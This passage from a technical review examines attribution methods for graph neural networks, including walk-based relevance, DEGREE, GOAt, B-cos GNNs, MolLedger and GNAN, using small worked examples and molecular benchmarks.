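They conclude that max pooling reduces sharing between node-level features in all three architectures. The drop is clear only for graph convolutional networks. With about 250 runs per row, chance could easily shift a difference by 4 points, which is more than the node-level drops for GIN and GAT. At the graph level, overlap more than halved for graph convolutional networks but rose for GIN and GAT, and the rise for GIN is too large to attribute to chance.

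Their explanation is that a maximum can't represent a conjunction in one channel. If triangles and hexagons both activate the same channel, the pooled value is just the larger of the two activations and doesn't show whether both shapes were present. Training should therefore push the two shapes onto separate channels.

This reasoning is sound for a single channel, but it doesn't fit the table well. It applies equally to all three architectures, but only one shows a clear drop. It also concerns pairs of ring sizes that belong to the same label, such as triangles and hexagons. The pairs that most often shared a direction were triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons, and no label combines either pair. A mean over one channel has a similar problem. Each graph contains one to nine copies of every ring size it includes, so a graph with many triangles and no hexagons could have the same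 mean as one with a few of each.

Cosines are an indirect test in any case, because they ignore where the channels lie. In the earlier example, oxygen at (1, 1) and charge at (1, −1) have a cosine of zero although they share both channels. Pertl and colleagues' alignment index tests the claim directly. Write $q_{fj}$ for the entry of feature $f$'s direction in channel $j$. For each of the $k$ features, the index divides the largest absolute entry by the length of the vector, and then averages the results:

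$$\text{AI}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f}\frac{\max_j|q_{fj}|}{\sqrt{\sum_j q_{fj}^2}}$$

The index is 1 if every feature has a channel to itself and $1/\sqrt d$ if every feature is spread equally over all $d$ channels. They measured it on PAIRWISE with a family of pooling functions ranging from the mean to the maximum, using 16 seeds per setting. The index generally rose as pooling became sharper, with some dips in narrow networks, where training was less stable. Sharper pooling at the end of the network mainly aligned the pooled features. To align the node-level features as well, they had to use sharper pooling inside the last message-passing layer.

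They give a different explanation for this result, and it fits better. Mean pooling passes the same gradient to every node in a channel, while sharper pooling passes more to the larger values, so a channel that already responds strongly to a feature gains the most. Noise also favors concentrating a feature in fewer channels. A feature of length 1 spread equally over 16 channels has a value of only 0.25 in each, and under max pooling a random spike at another node can easily exceed that. In a single channel, the feature has a value of 1, which a spike is much less likely to exceed.

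### Right number, wrong name

Superposition doesn't affect the arithmetic of the table. The entries still add up to the node contributions, and those plus the bias still add up to the logit. (The CONJUNCTION networks are a partial exception because they apply a ReLU after pooling.) But superposition can make a channel's label wrong. Suppose a channel with weight 2 has a value of 1 on nitro groups and 0.8 on carboxyl groups, and someone has labelled it "nitro" after looking only at molecules with nitro groups and no carboxyl groups. In a molecule with one carboxyl group and no nitro group, sum pooling gives the channel a contribution of 1.6. The network did add 1.6 to the logit, but a report that "nitro groups contributed 1.6" would be false because the contribution came from the carboxyl group.

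Single channels can be nearly useless as detectors even when the network represents the concept well. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for tropical cyclones in GraphCast, DeepMind's weather-forecasting graph network. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of cyclone nodes found with the share of detections that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best single channel scored 0.01, about the level of guessing. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each node vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The best of its 4,096 directions scored 0.48. Strengthening or weakening this direction inside GraphCast made the predicted storms stronger or weaker, so the network uses it.

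They studied a middle layer, and the autoencoder offered many more candidates than there are channels, so the gap could be smaller in the last layer of a molecule classifier. But the result suggests replacing the channels with learned directions as the columns of the table. If the autoencoder writes a node vector as $h_i = a + \sum_j \alpha_{ij} d_j + e_i$, with a constant vector $a$, directions $d_j$ of strength $\alpha_{ij}$, and an error $e_i$, then

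$$\frac{w\cdot h_i}{N}=\frac{w\cdot a}{N}+\sum_j\frac{(w\cdot d_j)\,\alpha_{ij}}{N}+\frac{w\cdot e_i}{N}$$

Each row still adds up exactly to the node's contribution if the table includes columns for the constant and the error. If the error column is large, the named directions account for only part of the prediction.

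## From final node representations back to input nodes

The splits by node and by channel both divide the logit among the vectors of the last message-passing layer. In that layer, an oxygen atom's vector also contains information from its neighbours. A path of three nodes, 1–2–3, shows how far this mixing can move the credit. Node 1 has the input value 36, and the other two have 0. Each layer replaces a node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The network then uses sum pooling with an output weight of 1 and no bias, so each node's contribution is its final value.

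| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 18 (60%) | 12 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 30 |
| After two layers | 15 (48%) | 10 (32%) | 6 (19%) | 31 |

After two layers, node 3 gets 19% of the logit, although the whole signal came from node 1's input. With many more layers, the three nodes' values converge and each node's share approaches a third. Mean pooling would divide every contribution by three and leave the percentages the same.

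A trained network doesn't have to spread information this much, because its weights can favour a node's own vector. But the contributions alone don't show how much the information has spread.

### Deleting a row and removing a node

Deleting node 3's row just before pooling lowers the logit by 6, which is its contribution. We could also blank node 3's input features but leave the node in place, or remove the node and its edges and rerun the network. The three changes give different results:

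| Node | Contribution | Delete its final row | Blank its input | Remove the node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −15 | −31 | −31 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | +5 |
| 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 | +5 |

Deleting a node's final vector doesn't change the other final vectors, but removing the node from the input graph does. Removal takes the node's features out of those vectors, cuts every path through it, and changes the weights in its neighbours' averages. Without node 3, node 2 averages two values instead of three, so nodes 1 and 2 both end at 18 and the logit rises to 36. Without node 2, node 1 has no neighbours and stays at 36.

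As with the far carbon in ethanol, node 2 has a positive contribution, yet removing it raises the logit.

### Following the signal along walks

To carry the split back to the input, we can follow each piece of the signal through the layers. A walk lists one node per layer, where each node is either the same as the previous one or a neighbour of it. Only five walks in the example start at node 1, and each is worth 36 times the averaging weights along the way:

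| Walk | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1→1 | 36 × 1/2 × 1/2 | 9 |
| 1→2→1 | 36 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 6 |
| 1→1→2 | 36 × 1/2 × 1/3 | 6 |
| 1→2→2 | 36 × 1/3 × 1/3 | 4 |
| 1→2→3 | 36 × 1/3 × 1/2 | 6 |

Grouping the walks by their last node gives the node contributions, 15, 10 and 6, while grouping the same walks by their first node gives the input attributions, 31, 0 and 0.

Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, explain a prediction by scoring walks through the graph. They prove that the walk scores add up to the output when every part of the network is piecewise linear and doubling a part's input doubles its output. Networks with ReLUs but no biases meet this condition.

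He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, use the same decomposition to study when such scores match the effect of a deletion. In a linear network, they score each edge in each layer by adding up the values of the walks that use it in that layer. They prove that the scores in any one layer add up to the output, and that deleting edges from that layer alone changes the output by exactly the sum of the deleted edges' scores.

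A bond in a molecule, however, is present in every layer. If we hold the averaging weights fixed, the edge between nodes 1 and 2 carries 16 points in the first layer and 12 in the second, 28 in total. Cutting it in both layers lowers the output by only 22 points, because the walk 1→2→1 crosses the edge twice and so is counted twice in the 28. The output is therefore not a linear function of the edges, even when the network is linear in the node features.

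With ReLUs, the match with deletion fails even within one layer, since deleting an edge can switch units on or off. He et al. recover a weaker result by assuming that every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability. The expected output is then a constant times the output of the network without its ReLUs. This result averages over random on-off patterns, but in a real molecule the atoms determine the pattern, so it guarantees nothing about a single prediction.

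In their experiments with ReLU networks, gradients still gave edge scores similar to those from deleting edges within a single layer. But when they gradually lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in all layers at once, the gradient changed sign for almost every edge in graph classification, though for few edges in node classification. For whole-graph predictions, the gradient in the intact graph is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing an edge.

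He and colleagues also use gradients to explain the behaviour of GNNExplainer, which learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge while trying to preserve the prediction. If an edge's gradient keeps the same sign throughout that range, the best weight is 1 for a positive gradient and 0 for a negative one. The weights then don't distinguish evidence against the class from irrelevant edges, a distinction that clipping also removes in CAM. On an artificial task where a node's class depended on whether it had more red or more blue neighbours, marking the edges with positive gradients gave almost the same output as GNNExplainer, with a cosine similarity of 0.998.

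### Three ways to share out a ReLU's output

The ReLU unit from the earlier example receives 3 from node A and −2 from node B, so it outputs 1. Its Möbius interactions are 3 for A, 0 for B and −2 for the pair, because B affects the output only by cancelling part of A's signal.

Schnake and colleagues' method, GNN-LRP, takes a trained network, one graph and the values of all the units in that graph. It starts at the output, divides it among the final node vectors, and then divides each share among the units in the layer below, keeping a separate score for every walk. In a graph convolutional layer, unit $k$ with score $R_k$ passes the following amount to unit $j$:

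$$\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{jk}=P_{jk}\,h_j\,\bigl(w_{jk}+\gamma\max(0,w_{jk})\bigr)$$

Here $P_{jk}$ is the mixing weight between the nodes that hold the two units, $h_j$ is the value of unit $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the learned weight. The rule passes everything down through an active ReLU and nothing through an inactive one.

The user chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$, the scores equal gradient times value, so A gets 3 and B gets −2. Schnake and colleagues call this version GNN-GI and use it as a baseline. A larger $\gamma$ gives positive weights more influence, which makes the scores less noisy in deep networks. With $\gamma=1$, A's 3 counts as 6, so A gets 6/4 = 1.5 and B gets −2/4 = −0.5 (assuming the nodes' own values are positive). The scores sum to 1 in both cases. When a network has biases, GNN-GI can leave much of the output unassigned. Schnake and colleagues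 report that LRP loses less of the output when the biases are negative.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DEGREE*, work forwards instead. The user picks a group of nodes as the target, and everything else is background. The method splits the input features into these two parts and sends both through the network side by side. Linear layers process each part separately and divide any bias in proportion to the parts' absolute values. At a ReLU, the target part $t$ goes first and the background part $u$ takes what is left:

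$$t' = \mathrm{ReLU}(t), \qquad u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(t+u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$$

The two parts always add up to the true output, which is 1 here. They are 3 and −2 when A is the target, and 0 and 1 when B is the target. The first part is the target's score, so the scores of A and B from separate runs add up to 3, not 1. When both nodes are the target, the score is 1, so the interaction is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2.

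In a network with sum or mean pooling and no biases, DEGREE's rules imply that the target's score equals the output after setting all the other nodes' features to zero, although Feng and colleagues present the method as an alternative to perturbing the input. On the three-node path, this gives 31 for node 1 and 0 for the others. The equivalence does not hold with biases or with max pooling, where DEGREE keeps the nodes that max pooling selected in the full graph.

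*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) multiplies out the whole network, writing its output as a sum of products. Each product is made of input features, edges, learned weights and one activation pattern per ReLU (the ratio of its output to its input, which is 1 or 0). GOAt treats the learned weights as constants and divides each product equally among its other factors. If a product equals 10 and contains three edges, each edge gets 10/3, because removing any one of them would make the product zero.

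In the ReLU example, the products are 3 and −2, and each contains one node's feature and the activation pattern. A gets 1.5, B gets −1, and the pattern gets 0.5. Since the pattern isn't an input, GOAt divides its share equally among all the inputs that can affect it, which gives A and B another 0.25 each. Lu and colleagues call this step an approximation. The final scores add up to the difference between the outputs with and without the input features.

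| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP, $\gamma=0$ | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| GNN-LRP, $\gamma=1$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DEGREE, one run per node | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GOAt | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Of the three methods, only DEGREE reveals the interaction between A and B at this ReLU, and only if we also run it on the pair. GNN-LRP and GOAt divide the interaction between them according to a convention.

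GOAt is also less of a departure from earlier methods than it seems. Lu and colleagues criticise gradient-based methods because gradients can vanish where the output has levelled off. He and colleagues prove that, apart from corrections for biases and activation patterns, GOAt's score for an edge or feature adds up the GNN-GI scores of the walks that contain it, each divided by the number of distinct factors in the product. (These walks specify a channel as well as a node at every step.)

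### Relays and real interactions

Walks can still show how nodes contribute jointly, which a single number per node can't. Schnake and colleagues score a group of nodes by adding up the scores of the walks that never leave the group. On the three-node path, node 1 alone scores 9, node 2 alone scores 0, and the two together score 25. The extra 16 comes from walks that visit both nodes.

"Interaction" has a limited meaning here, though, because nothing in this linear network combines the features of two nodes. Node 2 only relays node 1's signal. In the ReLU example, the two nodes do interact, but they lie on separate walks, and with $\gamma=0$ the −2 appears to be B's own effect. A group's score also differs from what the network would output for that group alone. Nodes 1 and 2 alone give a logit of 36, but their score is 25 because the walk scores keep the averaging weights of the full graph.

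Schnake and colleagues tested whether walks help by removing nodes in the order that should change the output least. For a graph convolutional network on artificial graphs, the average change was 1.93 with GNN-LRP, 2.55 with LRP scores for single input nodes, and 3.39 with a random order. Those node scores are equivalent to grouping GNN-LRP's walks by their first node, so the improvement comes from information about the rest of each walk. For molecules, walks lowered the error from 0.40 to 0.26 when the network predicted the dipole moment, but only from 5.44 to 5.39 (in thousands) when it predicted the energy.

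On molecules that cause mutations, GNN-LRP and DEGREE both highlight a nitro group together with the neighbouring carbon ring. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found that this combination was a strong indicator, which single-atom scores missed. In Feng and colleagues' example, the nitro group alone was moderately positive and the ring was negative, but the two joined together were strongly positive, a change of sign that one fixed score per atom cannot show.

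This finding could not raise DEGREE's score in its main test on these molecules, because the test counted only the N–H and N–O bonds as correct and treated the ring as irrelevant. DEGREE scored 0.875, where 1 is a perfect ranking of the bonds, compared with 0.836 for the best competitor and 0.787 for plain gradients.

Lu and colleagues later compared DEGREE with GOAt on artificial graphs that each contain one of two five-node shapes. When they fed only the highlighted parts back into the network, most of DEGREE's explanations for the two classes produced similar vectors, while the vectors from GOAt's explanations separated completely by class. GOAt also needed only three different explanations to cover every graph of one class. This consistency is weak evidence, since a method that always highlighted the same shape would also be consistent. The stronger evidence for GOAt is that deleting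 the edges it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than deleting those chosen by any other method tested, however many edges were deleted.

The best check that the walks reflect real interactions comes from simulations of liquids. In *Peering inside the black box*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024) trained graph networks to predict the energy of water and methane, with one node per molecule. They grouped the walks by how many different molecules each one visits. Walks through three molecules had scores near zero in methane but mattered in water, and two different architectures gave the same result. A separate model with only pairwise forces reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. Because that model did not depend on GNN-LRP, it independently supports the conclusion that three-way interactions matter in water.

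In *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) used walks to look for errors in what networks had learned. The interactions between atoms depended on the elements involved and on the other atoms nearby, as they should. But their strength did not follow the power-law decay that chemistry predicts at long distances. Networks that departed too far from such principles produced unstable simulations even when their energy predictions were very accurate.

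### The cost of listing every walk

The number of walks grows exponentially with the number of layers, which originally limited GNN-LRP to small graphs and shallow networks. Xiong and colleagues removed this limit for the scores of groups of nodes. Their method adds up the scores arriving at each node before moving to the next layer, instead of listing the walks. One backward pass therefore gives the group's total, and the computation grows only linearly with depth.

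Finding the most important walk is harder, because a walk's score is a sum over many routes through the channels. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) found an exact solution for walks that specify a channel at every step. For walks between nodes, they approximated the solution by averaging over channels. A method by He and colleagues replaces the averaging with a search that keeps the full gradient vectors. On a task where the network predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one, this search recovered 99.07% of the known infection paths, compared with 91.12% for the averaging method.

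They describe their search as exact, but this seems too strong. From each node, the search keeps only one continuation towards the output, chosen using the node's whole vector. Suppose three walks bring (1.5, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0, 2) to a node, and the two possible continuations have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The whole vector is (3, 2), so the search keeps (1, 0) and finds a walk that contributes 1.5. The best walk contributes 2, but it needs the continuation that the search discarded.

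### Networks that act as one linear map

Another approach is to design the network so that the split back to the input is exact from the start. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace each linear step and its ReLU with a B-cos unit, which has no bias:

$$f(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\;\hat w\cdot x$$

The weight vector $\hat w$ has length 1, and $\cos(x,\hat w)$ measures how closely the input $x$ aligns with it. For a given input, the cosine factor is a number, so the unit multiplies its input by a fixed set of weights. Summing over neighbours and pooling by sum are also linear, so the network equals a single linear map whose weights depend on the graph. Multiplying each input feature by its weight in this map gives contributions that add up exactly to the output.

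The node contributions sum exactly to the output, but they don't show interactions between nodes separately. Take $B=2$ and $\hat w=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and suppose node 1 sends (3, 0) and node 2 sends (0, 4). The combined input (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the unit outputs 5, of which node 1 contributes 1.8 and node 2 contributes 3.2. Alone, node 1 would produce 1.08 and node 2 would produce 2.56. The remaining 1.36 arises only when both are present, and it is divided between their contributions. An additive model would have no such term to divide, because no node's score depends on the others.

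ReLU networks without biases also give exact contributions, because they too act as a linear map at each input. Groß and colleagues argue that B-cos weights are more meaningful, since a unit responds strongly only when its input resembles its weights. Their evidence is how well the maps match known answers. In three datasets where they knew which nodes determine the class, they took as many top-scoring nodes as the answer contains. They then divided the number of nodes in both sets by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match.

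| Dataset | B-cos | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs with one of two shapes | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Molecules with a ring and two halogen atoms | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Handwritten digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Integrated gradients averages gradients while scaling the features up from zero. GSAT is a network that learns during training to ignore parts of the graph. A B-cos explanation took about 1 millisecond per graph, compared with 60 to 80 milliseconds for integrated gradients and around 300 milliseconds for GNNExplainer.

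These results compare different networks as well as different explanations. Integrated gradients and GNNExplainer were applied to an ordinary ReLU network, which may have relied less on the expected nodes. The B-cos maps could score higher because they are better explanations, because B-cos networks learn to use the expected nodes, or both.

The design lowered the F1 score on real molecules, from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against lung cancer cells, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on MolHIV. On the digits it raised the score from 0.86 to 0.93. With $B=1$, which makes the layers linear, the validation F1 score on NCI1 was only 0.58, compared with 0.70 at $B=2$. Groß and colleagues tested only networks that sum over neighbours, but their proof allows any fixed weights, so it should also cover averages.

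In the halogen dataset, the class depends on both the element and the positions of the two halogen atoms on the ring, and neither alone is enough to determine it. A perfect score means that the map identifies the eight atoms involved, but the score would be just as high if the network had learned only the element.

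## Why one prediction allows many splits, and models that build one in

Two networks can make the same prediction for every possible graph and still divide it among the nodes differently. Each set of node contributions correctly describes the arithmetic of its own network. Training compares predictions with labels, so it gives no reason to prefer one network to the other. Two short arguments prove that such pairs of networks exist.

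### Moving the zero point

Take a network with mean pooling and a linear head, and add the same vector $u$ to every node representation. The pooled vector becomes $g+u$, which raises the logit by $w\cdot u$. Lowering the bias by the same amount cancels the change:

$$w\cdot(g+u)+(b-w\cdot u)=w\cdot g+b$$

Every graph's logit stays the same, but each node contribution changes by $w\cdot u/N$. In the four-node example, the weights are (2, −1), and $u=(0,1)$ gives $w\cdot u=-1$. The contributions of A, B, C and D each fall by 0.25, from (2, 0.25, −0.75, 0) to (1.75, 0, −1, −0.25). The bias rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so the logit is still 2.0. B changes from weak evidence for the class to neutral, and D changes from neutral to evidence against it.

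Subtracting one class map from another removes a shift in the class weights but not this shift in the node vectors, which changes the difference between the two maps by $(w_c-w_{c'})\cdot u/N$ at every node.

The differences between nodes' scores and the ranking of the nodes stay the same. So does the effect of deleting a node's final vector under mean pooling, because it depends only on how far the node's score is from the average. Only the position of zero is arbitrary, and on most maps zero is the border between red and blue. Under sum pooling, the pooled vector grows by $Nu$, and a single bias can correct for that only if all graphs have the same number of nodes.

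### Moving credit between nodes

The second argument changes the ranking too. Take a network with sum pooling and add a final step in which each node hands out its vector, keeping some of it and passing the rest to its neighbours. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of node $j$'s vector that goes to node $i$. Each column of $M$ sums to one, because node $j$ hands out exactly what it had, so

$$\sum_i (MH)_{ik}=\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_i M_{ij}\Bigr)h_{jk}=\sum_j h_{jk}$$

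The pooled vector is the same as before, and so is the logit. On a three-node path with one channel, an output weight of 1 and no bias, suppose each node divides its value equally among itself and its neighbours:

| Extra steps | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1 |

All three splits are exact. In the earlier spreading example, each node took an average over its neighbourhood, which changed the logit as well as the shares. If each node instead passed its entire signal to its neighbours, one step would turn (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0), and node 2 would get all the credit for node 1's signal.

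The ambiguity affects only splits that use a network's internal values. If we delete an input atom and rerun the network, the result depends only on predictions, so it is the same for all of these networks. Shapley values of the input nodes are also the same, once we fix what replaces a missing node.

### A theorem about expressive power

One response is to design a network that produces atom scores and to train the scores as well as their sum. Ji (2026), in *MolLedger*, does this for properties that determine how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug. After ordinary message passing, the model computes

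$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^N s_i,\qquad s_i=\phi_3\Bigl(h_i,\ \phi_2\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j h_j,\ \tfrac1N\sum_j h_j\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ are small multi-layer networks. The first turns the pooled sum and mean into a context vector of eight numbers describing the whole molecule. The second combines this context vector with one atom's vector to give that atom's score. The atoms' scores add up exactly to the prediction, but the model is not limited to a linear function of the pooled vector.

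Ji proves that this form costs nothing in expressive power. Let $X$ be a molecule's collection of atoms, as they enter the last part of message passing, and let $f(X)$ be the property to predict. Choose any positive weight $u(x)$ for each possible atom. Then there are network parameters for which

$$s_x=u(x)\,\frac{f(X)}{\sum_{y\in X}u(y)}$$

and these scores add up to $f(X)$ for every molecule. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible atoms, a maximum molecule size $N_{\max}$, and a layer at least $N_{\max}+2$ wide.

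In the proof, each kind of atom has an identifying number $t$, and the atom's vector contains the powers $t^0, t^1, \dots, t^{N_{\max}}$ along with $u$. The sums of these powers over the molecule determine a polynomial whose roots are the atoms' numbers, so the pooled vector identifies every atom in the molecule. $\phi_2$ can use this vector to compute $f(X)$ and divide it by the total weight. $\phi_3$ then multiplies the result by the atom's own weight.

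The same theorem shows that predictions don't determine the scores, because $u$ can be any positive weighting. Suppose the correct value for ethanol (carbon–carbon–oxygen) is 3. Equal weights give each atom a score of 1. If $u$ gives oxygen four times the weight of carbon, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. If it gives carbon four times the weight of oxygen, they are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.33. The three models make the same prediction for every molecule, so accuracy tests can't distinguish them.

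All scores in a molecule have the same sign in this construction, but they don't have to. The context vector can also include the molecule's average of some other quantity $v$. Adding $v(x)$ minus this average to each atom's score can then give the scores different signs without changing their total.

In this construction, $\phi_2$ computes the whole prediction from the pooled vector, as any black-box network would, and $\phi_3$ only divides it among the nodes afterwards. A trained model need not work this way, but if it did, its scores would still add up exactly to the prediction. Additive scores therefore don't show that a model built its prediction from separate node contributions.

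### Anchoring the scores to chemistry

Ji recognises that many sets of scores give the same sum, and adds a second term to the training loss to choose among them. For ten of the eleven tasks, each atom has an anchor, a number from an existing chemical formula. One anchor is the Crippen score, which estimates how much an atom makes the molecule prefer fat to water. The other is the atom's contribution to the polar surface area. The loss for one molecule and task simplifies to

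$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{\sigma_y^2}+2\lambda\,(1\mp r)$$

where $\sigma_y^2$ corrects for the scale of the labels and $r$ is the correlation between scores and anchors across the molecule's atoms. The sign is minus if the property should rise with the anchor and plus if it should fall. Solubility, for instance, should fall as the Crippen score rises.

A molecule with $n$ atoms leaves $n-1$ scores free once the total is fixed. Ji points out that anchoring reduces this freedom to one dimension. If the correlation is perfect and positive, the scores must be

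$$s_i=\frac{\hat y}{n}+\gamma\,(a_i-\bar a)$$

where $a_i$ is the anchor, $\bar a$ is its average over the molecule, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. With anchors of −1, 0 and 1 and a prediction of 3, the scores are $1-\gamma$, 1 and $1+\gamma$. The network then decides the total and the contrast of the map, while the anchor decides the pattern.

### How the scores compare with other methods

The data cover 14,539 molecules and 11 tasks, and the test molecules have different core structures from the training molecules. Ji compares MolLedger with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and WISP, which are all applied to an ordinary pooled network with a hidden layer after pooling. LIME fits a linear model to the predictions for 300 copies of the molecule, each with different atoms masked. WISP replaces each atom with other elements and averages the change in the prediction.

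The exactness gap is the difference between the prediction and the sum of the scores, after subtracting a baseline prediction if the method has one. For two molecules that differ in one fragment, leakage is the share of the change in scores that falls on their common core, so a change of 0.2 in the core and 0.8 in the fragment gives a leakage of 0.2. Concordance is the probability that an atom with a relevant property scores higher than an atom without it, or lower if the property should lower the score. The concordance expected by chance is 0.5.

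The table uses three of the tasks: logD (how much the drug distributes into fat rather than water at a given acidity), permeability through a layer of intestinal cells, and efflux (how strongly the cells pump the drug out). For concordance, the relevant atoms are hydrophobic atoms for logD and hydrogen-bond acceptors for efflux.

| Method | Exactness gap, logD | Leakage, logD | Leakage, permeability | Concordance, logD | Concordance, efflux |
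|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolLedger | 0 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| MolLedger without context | 0 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MolLedger without anchors | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| WISP | 3.12 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Grad-CAM's gap of 1.15 is almost three times the pooled network's average error in predicting logD, which is 0.40. Integrated gradients have a much smaller gap, but only with 256 steps per molecule, so they take more than twice as long as every other method except WISP.

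The version without context is a linear head on the pooled sum and mean, so its scores are ordinary node contributions. It predicts some properties much less accurately. For kinetic solubility, its average error is 146.5, compared with 76.0 for the full model and 69.2 for the pooled network. For logD, the three models' errors are almost equal, at 0.41, 0.40 and 0.40.

Leakage is harder to interpret than the exactness gap. A low value doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because giving each element a fixed score would produce no leakage whatever the network did. Ji also accepts that leakage would be justified in one pair tested for efflux, where the new fragment changed the importance of hydrogen-bond acceptors in the core, so high leakage isn't always an error.

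### Does an anchored score explain the model?

An anchored score explains the prediction in the sense that it is a term in the model's sum. But the theorem shows that a model with quite different scores could make the same prediction, so the pattern of scores needs separate evidence. Ji's main evidence is concordance. Ji argues that high concordance shows the model has learned chemistry and not just memorised the anchor, because the properties used to measure concordance differ from the anchors.

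The properties are different but closely related. Hydrogen-bond acceptors are polar atoms, and polar surface area is the anchor for efflux. The Crippen score measures something close to hydrophobicity. A map that copied the anchor would probably do well, but the comparison doesn't include the anchor alone, so it doesn't show how well. Without anchors, MolLedger's concordance is about the same as Grad-CAM's and below WISP's on logD. The large improvement on efflux therefore comes from the anchor, not the additive design.

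The results for GNAN, a simpler additive model that Ji also trained with anchors, support the same conclusion. GNAN's concordance was 0.97 on logD and 0.95 on efflux, higher than MolLedger's, although its error on logD was twice as large. Evidently, a model can predict poorly and still produce scores that look sensible if its training rewards such scores.

In another test, Ji compared the change in the swapped fragment's score with the measured change in the property. On logD, the average error was 0.38 for MolLedger, 0.89 for Grad-CAM and 0.98 for integrated gradients. This test is better evidence for additive scores than concordance is, because the measured change doesn't come from the anchor. Removing the anchors changed the error by at most 0.06 on the six largest tasks, and removing the context changed it by at most 0.05, which suggests that a plain linear head explains such swaps about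 as well as the more complicated model.

Anchoring can also give atoms scores with the wrong sign. In one pair of molecules, replacing a flexible chain ending in an amino group with a rigid ring slows the drug's breakdown by liver cells. The chain speeds up breakdown because enzymes can attack it, but its Crippen scores are negative. The unanchored model correctly gave all the chain's atoms positive scores, while the anchored model gave negative scores to its oxygen and amino group. Grad-CAM and WISP also got the sign right for both fragments. Across the training molecules, the summed Crippen scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with this property, so there was little reason to expect them to be a good guide.

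An anchored map that marks the hydrophobic atoms is therefore not evidence that the network learned their importance from the data. A departure from the anchor is more informative, because it arose despite a penalty.

### GNAN: one model, two exact splits

A model can also narrow the choice by limiting what its node scores depend on. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, replace message passing with one learned function $f_k$ for each input feature and one function $\rho$ of distance. Their model, GNAN, adds up

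$$\sum_i\sum_j \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\,\rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1+d_{ij}}\right)\sum_k f_k(x_{jk})$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of nodes at that distance from $i$. For classification, a sigmoid follows. Each function takes a single number, so plots can show the whole model. For Mutagenicity, two plots and a bias of −5.67 are enough.

Every term involves two nodes, a source $j$ that supplies the features and a receiver $i$. The terms can be grouped by source or by receiver, and each grouping gives a different exact split. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues derive both formulas and use the receiver version to draw their molecules.

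Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues object in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (2026) that the receiver scores mix each node's contribution with those of its neighbours. In their example, node $u$'s features contribute 1 and those of its neighbour $v$ contribute 0. The distance weight is 1 from a node to itself and 0.5 between neighbours.

| | Node $u$ | Node $v$ | Total |
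|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by receiver | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grouped by source | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The receiver version credits $v$ with 0.5, although all the feature evidence comes from $u$. If the scores are meant to show where the evidence originates, the source version does that. The receiver score of 0.5 equals the drop in the total, from 1.5 to 1, when we delete $v$ and recompute. Deleting $u$ lowers the total by 1.5, which is $u$'s source score, so neither split gives both deletion effects.

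Their second objection is that the height of a plotted curve means nothing by itself, because multiplying all the feature functions by a constant and dividing $\rho$ by it changes every curve but no prediction. (The node scores don't change, because they use the product.) They also show that GNAN can miss structure, because graphs with different connections can have the same distances. For example, a triangular prism contains triangles, while the graph that joins each of three nodes to each of three others doesn't. In both graphs, every node has three neighbours and two nodes at distance two, so if all the nodes have the same features, GNAN must give both graphs the same prediction.

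### Scores that depend only on the node itself

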